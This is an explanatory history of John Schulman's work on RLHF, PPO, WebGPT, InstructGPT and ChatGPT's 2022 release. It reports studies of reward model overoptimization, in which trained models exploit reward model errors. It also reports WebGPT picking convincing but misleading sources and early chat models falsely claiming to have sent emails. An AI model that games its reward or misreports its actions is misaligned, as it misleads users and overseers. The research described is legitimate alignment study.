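# John Schulman and the team that built ChatGPT

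## Schulman's turn to language models and the training method behind ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers users' typed questions and requests, and users can follow up. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. OpenAI built the first version on GPT-3.5, a successor to its models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), and trained it further to behave like a helpful assistant. John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, receiving a score called the reward for what it tries and shifting toward whatever scores well.

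Journalists often call Schulman an architect of ChatGPT, though accounts differ in how much they credit to him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Co-Founder John Schulman Leaves Rival Firm Anthropic* (2025) calls him "one of the leading architects". Dwarkesh Patel, in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* from May 2024, introduced him as having led ChatGPT's creation. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) credited him more narrowly with leading the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that resulted in ChatGPT. The narrower description is easier to defend, though Schulman did not invent RLHF. In April 2023 he told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the first version resembling OpenAI's practice at the time came from a paper by Paul Christiano and others on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's safety team then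 applied the idea to language models that summarize text, and Schulman joined after that.

Schulman had come to the subject from robotics. He studied physics at Caltech, went to Berkeley for a doctorate in neuroscience, and switched to machine learning after a stint in the roboticist Pieter Abbeel's lab. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate. His best-known work from those years is two reinforcement learning algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and its simpler successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017). By 2024 he was helping to lead OpenAI's post-training team and headed its alignment science, according to CRN's *OpenAI Co-Founder Jumps To AI Rival Anthropic To ‘Gain New Perspectives’*. That August he left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI executives. He wanted to focus on AI alignment (getting AI systems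 to try to do what people want) and return to hands-on technical work, and said that OpenAI had not neglected alignment research. He left Anthropic after five months. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup* that he was joining a company that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, was starting. Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) named him as its chief scientist when it launched that February, and he still held the post in September 2026.

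### Why he changed direction

Schulman told Patel in 2024 that when GPT-2 came out, he already thought training ever larger models on ever more text was a good idea, but "I wasn't completely sold on it being revolutionizing everything." After GPT-3, he changed what he and his team worked on. He had already given much the same account on the podcast TalkRL in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, saying that GPT-3 had astonished him and that he had concluded the next problem was to make such models useful.

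GPT-3 was a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. A base model learns to continue any document on the web in the same style, whether a newspaper report or a joke on a forum. Someone who types in a question may therefore get an answer, a riddle, or several more questions, since all of these follow questions somewhere on the internet. According to Schulman, the model largely had the knowledge already but had the wrong objective.

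Reinforcement learning can give a model a different objective if somebody can supply the reward. This was easy in the benchmarks on which Schulman had built his reputation, because a programmer could write the reward as code, such as points in a game or the distance a simulated robot runs. For tasks outside a simulator, he asked on TalkRL, "But where does the reward function come from?" Nobody can write a formula for a good explanation or a good poem. His answer was that people have to look at what the AI did and judge it, which gets harder with more difficult tasks. He also said that the quality of these human judgments often matters more than the details of the algorithm, which he had designed himself.

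### How RLHF works

By March 2022, OpenAI had published its procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which describes its use for InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models that preceded ChatGPT. Schulman is one of the paper's twenty authors; Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike led the team.

In the first step, called supervised fine-tuning, contractors known as labelers write good answers to a collection of prompts, and engineers train the base model to imitate those answers. The resulting model usually attempts the task, and all later steps build on it.

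Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. Ouyang and colleagues gave labelers between four and nine answers at a time, because a single ranking yields many pairwise comparisons (36 for nine answers). Schulman said on TalkRL that in some projects a rater could spend half an hour comparing two long answers, and the training would use only one bit of information from it, which answer the rater preferred. His colleagues had also collected separate ratings for coherence and accuracy, but got little benefit from them.

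The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair that a labeler has judged, training tries to make this loss small:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$, gives each answer a score $r_\theta$, and $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training averages the loss $\ell$ over all the pairs in a ranking before it averages over rankings, so a long ranking counts no more than a short one.

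Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler will prefer the first answer. If the labeler does, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeler prefers the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores toward each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score would not change it. This is why the InstructGPT team shifted the scale so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

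With a reward model in place, reinforcement learning can begin. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the language model adjusts so as to score higher. The score alone is a risky target, because the reward model has seen only a limited range of text and may give high marks to strange answers outside it. The training therefore deducts a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from where it started:

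$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

$R$ is the reward that training maximizes. $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the supervised model that training started from. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the reward falls as the model drifts from that supervised model. The logarithm's average over answers written by the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

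With an illustrative weight of 0.02, an answer that scores 1.2 and has a log-ratio of 20 nets 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. An answer that scores 1.0 and has a log-ratio of 5 nets 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and wins, despite its lower score from the reward model. A log-ratio of 20 means that the trained model is almost half a billion times likelier than the original to write exactly that answer. Over an answer of 200 tokens, this takes an increase of only about 10% in the probability of each token. The first answer would have won with any weight below about 0.013.

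RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded their final models for continuing to predict ordinary web text well.

Something still has to turn rewards into changes in the network, and that is the job of PPO. Its difficulty is step size. A batch of sampled answers shows which choices turned out well, but if the model moves too far on the strength of one batch, its performance can collapse. TRPO had dealt with this by putting a hard limit on how far each update could move the policy (the term in reinforcement learning for the system that chooses actions, here the language model). That worked, but it was complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a simpler objective:

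$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\phi) = \hat{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

For a language model, each step $t$ is the choice of one token, and $\hat{E}_t$ is an average over the steps in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ (written $r_t$ in the paper) is the probability of that token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch, so it starts at 1. The advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, is an estimate of how much better the choice turned out than expected. Another network, the value function, provides the expected result. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the paper suggests $\epsilon = 0.2$.

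If a token has an advantage of 1, raising its probability by 20% increases its term in the objective from 1 to 1.2. Raising it by 50% still gives 1.2, so going beyond 20% on this batch gains nothing. The minimum deliberately makes the rule asymmetric. If the advantage is −1 and the token has become 50% more likely, the term is the full −1.5, so training still pushes the probability back down.

The 2017 evidence for PPO came from simulated robots and Atari games, not language. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behavior earned 0 and the best run earned 1, the version with clipping set at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. Across 49 Atari games, PPO beat ACER, a more complicated method, by 30 games to 18 on reward over the whole of training, but ACER won 28 to 19 on performance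 at the end of training. PPO was appealing because it was simple and dependable, and those qualities carried over to language models better than a lead on any one benchmark would have.

Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much training changes the model. Clipping limits how quickly the model moves away from its own version of moments earlier, while the penalty limits how far it moves in total from the supervised model.

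After a round of PPO, the reward model is out of date because the language model now writes answers unlike those the labelers ranked. Schulman described the remedy on TalkRL: collect fresh comparisons on the new answers, refit the reward model and run reinforcement learning again. In practice, InstructGPT followed this procedure only loosely, since most of the comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models trained with PPO.

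### What goes wrong with a reward model

In the same October 2022 interview, Schulman named two weaknesses, one of which lies with the raters. Random disagreement among them worried him little, since a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one, but he was more concerned about consistent bias, which extra data does not average out. For example, he said people often prefer longer answers, so the model learns to be wordy unless raters are instructed to reward brevity.

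The other weakness is in the optimization. A model trained for a high score will "exploit the errors in the reward model", as he put it, and eventually produce bad answers that score well. He thought this was worse than the usual trouble networks have with unfamiliar inputs, because the training actively searches for inputs on which the reward model fails.

That month he also published a measurement of the effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford the number of human labels that such a study needs, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimized language models against the small ones, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted

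$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak comes at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Past it, the small reward model reports continued improvement while the answers get worse by the gold standard. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

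Ouyang and colleagues had included the KL penalty to limit this kind of damage, but Gao and colleagues found that it did no more for the gold score than stopping the training early. They warned that this finding could depend on their settings. Their experiment also addresses only one of the two weaknesses Schulman described. The gold model had learned from human labelers, so if the labelers were too fond of long answers, the gold score would have overstated the quality of those answers.

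Both problems have outlasted the original form of RLHF. Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, and found that smaller models relied more on length. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* was still investigating how much achievable quality is lost to overoptimization, and it described accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. It also notes that the 2022 study never found an explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

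PPO has also lasted, though in altered form. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from PPO's clipped objective but proposes removing the clipping. Value functions have fallen out of favor, which Schulman discussed in a December 2025 interview, according to a summary on daily.dev. According to a digest of one of his posts on Backlist, the ratio and the clipping turned out to help with language models for reasons not anticipated in the 2017 paper, such as numerical error and training in which parts of the system are out of sync.

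The biggest change is that developers now use reinforcement learning for much more than training on human preferences. In the September 2026 discussion with Patel, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, described the current recipe as the transformer (the standard language model architecture) plus reinforcement learning, with developers scaling up the number of environments. These are practice tasks, such as coding, where software can often check the result. Human preference is therefore now one of several sources of reward in post-training, and it matters most where no program can check the answer. Patel also asked his guests what technical obstacle would be the most likely reason if superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, did not exist by 2036. Schulman suggested that progress might keep getting held up where models have worse judgment than people or cannot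 check their own work well enough.

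## WebGPT and InstructGPT, 2021 to early 2022

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback in two projects, WebGPT and InstructGPT. Schulman helped lead WebGPT, which answered questions by searching the web. Other people did most of the work on InstructGPT, which was closer to ChatGPT in purpose.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) states that Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton, Suchir Balaji and Schulman jointly led the project, wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. The idea for the project came from Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Schulman is listed as the last author. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike. Ouyang and colleagues marked nine of the paper's twenty authors as primary, but not Schulman. He said on TalkRL that he "wasn't a core contributor" and had helped with the reinforcement learning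 infrastructure and some of the training details.

The two groups overlapped. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu of InstructGPT advised the WebGPT team, and Hilton was an author on both papers. In his 2022 post *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Hilton counted both projects as alignment research but named the Alignment and reinforcement learning teams separately. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* attributed ChatGPT to Schulman's team. The commenter guessed that even without RLHF, Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and built something equally good. The timing matches Schulman's own account.

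### How WebGPT answers a question

WebGPT revived an idea from OpenAI's early years, when a project called World of Bits tried to train agents to use a web browser by looking at the pixels on the screen. Schulman said on TalkRL that the project was "way too early", and OpenAI dropped it for a few years. GPT-3 made the idea practical, because software could turn web pages into text for the model to read. GPT-3 also often stated falsehoods fluently, which gave the team a second reason to try it. The team started with trivia questions, found that web search helped quite easily, and moved on to paragraph-length answers. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

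One question, which the team chose at random from the ELI5 test set, was why we decided that certain words were "bad". To answer it, the model receives the question and a text description of what the browser is showing, and replies with a command. A search command goes to Microsoft's Bing, and the results come back as text. The model can then click on a link by giving its number, scroll, or look for a phrase on the page. Its only memory of earlier steps is a short summary in the description.

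When a passage looks useful, the model issues a quote command, and the software saves the extract with the page's title and web domain. For the question about bad words, it saved three extracts from a Vermont Public Radio page and one each from the sites UVA Today and Babbel. Browsing stops when the model ends it or reaches a limit on actions or quoted text. The model then writes its answer, given only the question and the saved extracts. Here it wrote that there is no single answer, because each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. For this it cited the second radio extract, which makes the same point in nearly the same words. It cited two of the five extracts in total.

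A rater who knows nothing about the psychology of swearing can check that sentence by reading the extract and seeing whether it supports the claim. Without references, the rater would have to guess where the claim came from and look for evidence, which is slow, and two raters might do it quite differently. Nakano and colleagues therefore told their contractors they needn't do independent research, and asked them to judge whether each claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge. Comparing two answers still took about ten minutes. Two contractors agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, and contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time.

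This procedure measures whether a claim is supported, and a supported claim can still be false. In its post on WebGPT, OpenAI warned that a sufficiently capable model would choose sources that people find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence, and reported early signs of this. The model also tended to accept whatever a question assumed. In a small test of 60 questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions, Nakano and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the model made more errors when the question took the false belief for granted. They proposed debate, in which models learn to find evidence on both sides, as a possible remedy.

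### WebGPT's results

The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, in which people used the browser to answer questions, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. The data came from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied around half of it. The best model had 175 billion parameters, like the largest GPT-3. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not be expected to pass 50%, so this one probably learned something from the comparisons that it had not learned from the demonstrations. The team acknowledged that an imitating model might still pass 50% by being less erratic than the people it copies.

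Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the references and gave new contractors only brief instructions. The 69% is higher than the 56% but is weaker evidence, because raters had no sources to check, the two kinds of answer differed in style, and some Reddit questions had only a few low-effort replies.

TruthfulQA is a harder test of accuracy, with short questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The two figures differ because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged caution, gave that reply to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always attempted an answer. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people, partly because it sometimes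 quoted unreliable sites. In one failure the team highlighted, it said that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

The WebGPT team had two ways of using its reward model. One was PPO, which changes the language model so that it earns higher scores. The other leaves the language model alone. It writes $n$ answers to a question $x$, and the software returns the one with the highest score:

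$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} r_\theta(x,y)$$

This is best-of-$n$ sampling, or rejection sampling. It needs no further training, but every question now costs $n$ browsing sessions instead of one.

Both methods started from the same 175-billion-parameter model, which had only learned to imitate the demonstrations. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to that model's ordinary answers 68% of the time, and they preferred the PPO model's answers 58% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale, where a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. Best-of-64 therefore gained more than twice as much, but it used 64 times as many attempts per question. PPO still helped somewhat when computing power for answering was scarce.

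Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations but did not test them separately. Many attempts may help, especially on the web, where a promising link can turn out to be useless. With 64 attempts the model visits far more sites, and the reward model scores what it found with hindsight. The reward model had also learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained models, with or without best-of-$n$, so it may have been easier for PPO to exploit. PPO also has settings that need tuning, unlike best-of-$n$.

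Combining PPO with best-of-$n$ was hardly better than using best-of-$n$ alone. PPO makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from, and both methods exploit the same flaws in the same reward model. Careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of its initial gap with PPO. The WebGPT models in the main evaluation therefore did not use PPO, although Schulman, its inventor, was one of the project's leaders.

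Choosing $n$ took some care. Testing every value with human raters would have been expensive, and the reward model that picks the answers cannot fairly grade its own picks. The team trained a second reward model on separate data to do the grading. They then wrote $N$ answers once, sorted them from worst to best by the first model's score as $S_1,\dots,S_N$, and estimated the result of best-of-$n$ as

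$$\hat{R}_n(x) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} w_i\, r_{\text{val}}(x,S_i), \qquad w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

where $r_{\text{val}}$ is the second model's score. The weight $w_i$ is the share of all possible groups of $n$ answers in which $S_i$ comes out on top. With three answers and $n=2$, there are three possible pairs. The best answer wins two of them and the middle one wins the third, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For a fixed amount of computing, the team found that some sampling paid off but that too much would have been better spent on a larger model. They settled on 4 answers for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

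### InstructGPT

Unlike WebGPT, which was a research prototype, InstructGPT went into a product. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models, after more than a year in beta, were the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models. Leike explained the difference from GPT-3 in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if predicting the text of a random webpage. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

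OpenAI posted the paper on its website the same day. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to recognize and handle sensitive prompts. The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts needed no human answers. At first the contractors had to write prompts themselves, because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. Once an early InstructGPT was available on OpenAI's website, customers' requests became the main source of prompts.

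The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes it unlikely that the model had just learned the preferences of the original 40 contractors, though both groups were hired through the same two companies.

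InstructGPT also made up less information. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a document, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The improvement on TruthfulQA is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results they called the improvements "small but significant".

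Supervised fine-tuning and PPO for the largest model took only about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. OpenAI took the difference as a sign that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Schulman held a similar view, that base models had the knowledge but the wrong objective.

The standard tests on which RLHF made the model worse covered reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", and worried that it would give developers a reason to prefer models without such training. With their remedy, the extra reward for predicting ordinary text, the model maximized

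$$J(\phi) = E\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward after the KL penalty. The second is higher when the model assigns high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, and the weight $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. Adding the second term reduced the drop in scores on every test without making the contractors like the answers less. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on the sentence-completion test, but still scored lower on reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores.

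InstructGPT was also too compliant. During training, the team had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm, and left teaching a model to refuse for later. The model usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3. It also accepted nonsensical premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several explanations. It hedged on simple questions too, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. Schulman worried about this kind of consistent bias in raters.

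The name "InstructGPT" covers more than one training method. In a footnote to the January announcement, OpenAI said that the models customers were using came from a "slightly different training method" than the paper's. Later, a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed OpenAI's description of two models in its API. text-davinci-002 was trained without reinforcement learning, by imitating human demonstrations and model answers that labelers had given the top rating. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using RLHF with PPO. The published PPO results therefore may not describe the model a given customer was using.

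Few of those customers were asking for a chatbot. Chat made up only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the reward model's data, while 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as a story. OpenAI combined instruction and chat data only later, for ChatGPT. InstructGPT's training treated each prompt as a complete task, with one response and one score. Schulman said on TalkRL that a conversation that could be scored only at its end would need a somewhat different method, but that his own work had not yet required one.

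## Building the chat model and releasing it, 2022

WebGPT took one question and wrote one answer. People usually want to ask follow-up questions, though, and sometimes a question is so ambiguous that the system should ask for clarification. Schulman told Patel that after the first version of WebGPT, it was clear that the next version, which became ChatGPT, should be conversational.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

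Schulman gave this account in May 2024, about a year and a half after the release. His team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on it for most of that year. They quickly noticed it was good at helping with code. It could also browse the web, as WebGPT had, but they came to put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much. Friends and family tried the assistant for a while, and the team began to think about a public release.

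OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August. Its main reinforcement learning effort was instruction following, because customers were using instruction-following models, and that work produced the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. They occasionally gave amazing answers, but they also made a lot up and some of what they wrote was "pretty unhinged", so OpenAI could not release them yet. They still caused enough excitement that people "forgot about chat for a little while", as Schulman put it. His team kept improving the chat model and ended up mixing the instruction data with the chat data, hoping to combine the strengths of both.

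The launch post of 30 November 2022 supports him on the base model and the data. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT came from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, and that it had converted the InstructGPT dataset into dialogue and mixed it with new conversations. Human trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides of these conversations, with suggestions from a model. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times. Trainers judged single messages rather than whole conversations, which fits what Schulman had said on TalkRL that October.

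OpenAI called ChatGPT a "sibling" of InstructGPT and did not mention WebGPT or browsing in the post's account of the training. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, described it similarly in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), an oral history for MIT Technology Review, saying the team had "added some conversational data and tuned the training process a bit". This makes ChatGPT sound like InstructGPT with some chat added, whereas Schulman described a separate branch that took in the instruction data late. Both versions fit the final mixture of data. Fedus may have made the work sound small because he was explaining why the team hadn't wanted to oversell the model.

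In a later podcast episode (OpenAI, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that weeks before the launch "we hadn't started on the project yet, I think", which is harder to reconcile with a year's work. He was joking about how late the team chose the name, and he probably meant the public product, not the underlying model.

### Schulman's case for chat

Schulman thought chat gave both the model and the people training it a clearer task. An instruction model was supposed, roughly, to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, and he considered that task poorly defined. Two labelers might reasonably disagree, for instance, about whether a model given half a product description should finish it, correct it or comment on it. With chat, he told Patel, "people had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like." He said this gave the model a more coherent personality and made it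 easier to get sensible behavior reliably.

Schulman's best example is about how the model described its own abilities. When a user asked for an email to be sent, early versions played the part of an assistant and replied that they had sent it, although they had no means of doing so. The team wrote a small number of examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and mixed them in with the rest of the data. Schulman recalled "something like 30 examples", though he wasn't sure of the number. The model then also said it couldn't do things that the examples had not covered. This is his recollection and not a published experiment, but it is plausible that a few examples would be enough, since they all teach the model that the assistant can only write text.

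Raters' intuitions also produced behavior nobody had planned. Leike told Heaven that no one had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Raters ranked answers containing it highly. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the raters had a list of criteria such as truthfulness, but began to favor other things they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you're not.

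By the launch, the model overused that phrase, and OpenAI listed this among ChatGPT's limitations, along with long-windedness. It blamed overoptimization and raters' preference for long answers, both of which Schulman had described on TalkRL the month before, and cited his paper with Gao and Hilton on overoptimization. The model also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, although clarifying questions had been one of Schulman's two reasons for making WebGPT's successor conversational.

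It is hard to say how much the chat format helped. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT performed much like the earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and better at inferring what users wanted. Fedus said the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact", but neither of them gave a measurement. Schulman later compared ChatGPT with an instruction model that OpenAI had released shortly before and had also trained with reinforcement learning. He thought the instruction model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and its own limits. The two models differed in training data as well as format, so the comparison can't show which caused the differences he described.

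### Why imitation can teach a model to make things up

Working on chat also changed Schulman's view of hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. He told Patel he had realized that fairly simple methods could greatly reduce it, though not eliminate it. He lectured on the subject at Berkeley in April 2023. OpenAI summarized the argument in the launch post: trainers write example answers from their own knowledge, but the model's best answer depends on what the model knows, so imitating the trainers can mislead it.

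Suppose a trainer writes an example in which a user asks when a minor poet was born and the assistant answers "1874". If the base model picked up that date from its training text, the example trains it to report facts it has learned. If not, the example trains it to produce a plausible year in a confident tone. Writing "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold facts it has learned. More careful writing doesn't solve the problem, because the trainer can't see whether the model has learned the answer. The made-up emails were easier to fix because every trainer knew the model couldn't send one.

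Reinforcement learning can help because the model writes its own answers, and the reward can depend on whether those answers are right. As an illustration (OpenAI's reward model had no such fixed values), let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $c$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile on average when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

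The model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right if $c = 1$, or more than 75% likely if $c = 3$. To follow such a rule, a model needs some sense of how likely it is to be right, and Schulman thought models had one. He told Patel that training to predict text makes base models very well calibrated, meaning their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, and that chat models keep some awareness of what they know.

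OpenAI named two obstacles, and the same arithmetic shows how both arise. First, training a model to be cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. If $c = 9$, the threshold is 90%, so the model declines a question it would get right 85% of the time. Second, reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Its reward came from people's preferences, and people miss errors. If $c = 1$ and raters mistake half of all wrong answers for right ones, a wrong answer earns 1 point half the time and loses 1 the other half. It averages 0, the same as "I don't know", so the model loses nothing by guessing. How much reinforcement learning reduces hallucination therefore depends on how well raters can check facts, a problem the WebGPT team had tried to solve with references.

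### Who built it

OpenAI credited 87 people in the launch post. Schulman comes first, followed by eleven people in alphabetical order by first name, from Barret Zoph to Shengjia Zhao. The alphabetical order ends there. OpenAI did not explain the arrangement, but it looks like a leader, a core team of eleven and then everyone else. Besides Zoph and Zhao, the eleven were Fedus, Rapha Gontijo Lopes, Christina Kim, Jacob Menick, Luke Metz, Michael Pokorny, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, Jiayi Weng and Hilton, who had led WebGPT with Schulman. Leike, Ryan Lowe and Long Ouyang, who worked on InstructGPT, appear much further down, as does Turley.

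This agrees with Manke, who called Schulman the leader of the reinforcement learning team, the name Hilton had also used in 2022. Patel introduced Schulman as the leader of the post-training team, which was his job in 2024. That December, after Schulman had left, The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) called Fedus the head of post-training. "Post-training" arguably describes the 2022 work better, since much of it was collecting conversations and supervised fine-tuning, but using the team's later name for that year would be an anachronism.

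Others have received similar credit. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that Mira Murati, as chief technology officer, oversaw the development and release of ChatGPT. Heath, in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, said that Turley had been leading its development "since the very beginning". These claims are compatible if Schulman led the training of the model, Turley led the product around it, and Murati was the executive responsible for both. The launch post's list leaves out Murati, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, so it seems to record hands-on work and gives little evidence of who decided to release the model.

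### The decision to release

In a February 2023 article quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues had decided in autumn 2022 to shelve the chatbot and concentrate on tools for particular fields. According to Forbes, they reversed course in November, after the specialized tools had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the chatbot in an interview with Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it."

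Schulman also remembered chat being neglected that autumn, but he attributed this to excitement about GPT-4 and did not mention a decision to shelve anything. The executives may have dropped the plan for a release while the researchers carried on. Fedus described the mood more positively than Brockman did. He told Heaven that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the chatbot, though he knew that many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot had failed.

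In November 2023, The Atlantic added another motive, citing unnamed sources who said that rumors of a chatbot in development at Anthropic had spread inside OpenAI before its leaders ordered a quick launch. Schulman, Fedus, Leike and Agarwal did not mention a rival when they explained the release to Heaven, but they were describing why they thought the model was ready, and others may have chosen the date.

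"You can't wait until your system is perfect to release it," Schulman said. Testers had used earlier versions for a few months and liked them. He and his colleagues worried most that the model made things up, but InstructGPT and other language models that were already available did the same. They decided that ChatGPT would be good enough to release if it was more accurate and safer than those models. Their tests, which Schulman called limited, suggested that it was a bit better, so they went ahead. Agarwal made the same comparison, saying that GPT-3.5 also produced all the kinds of unwanted outputs they had found.

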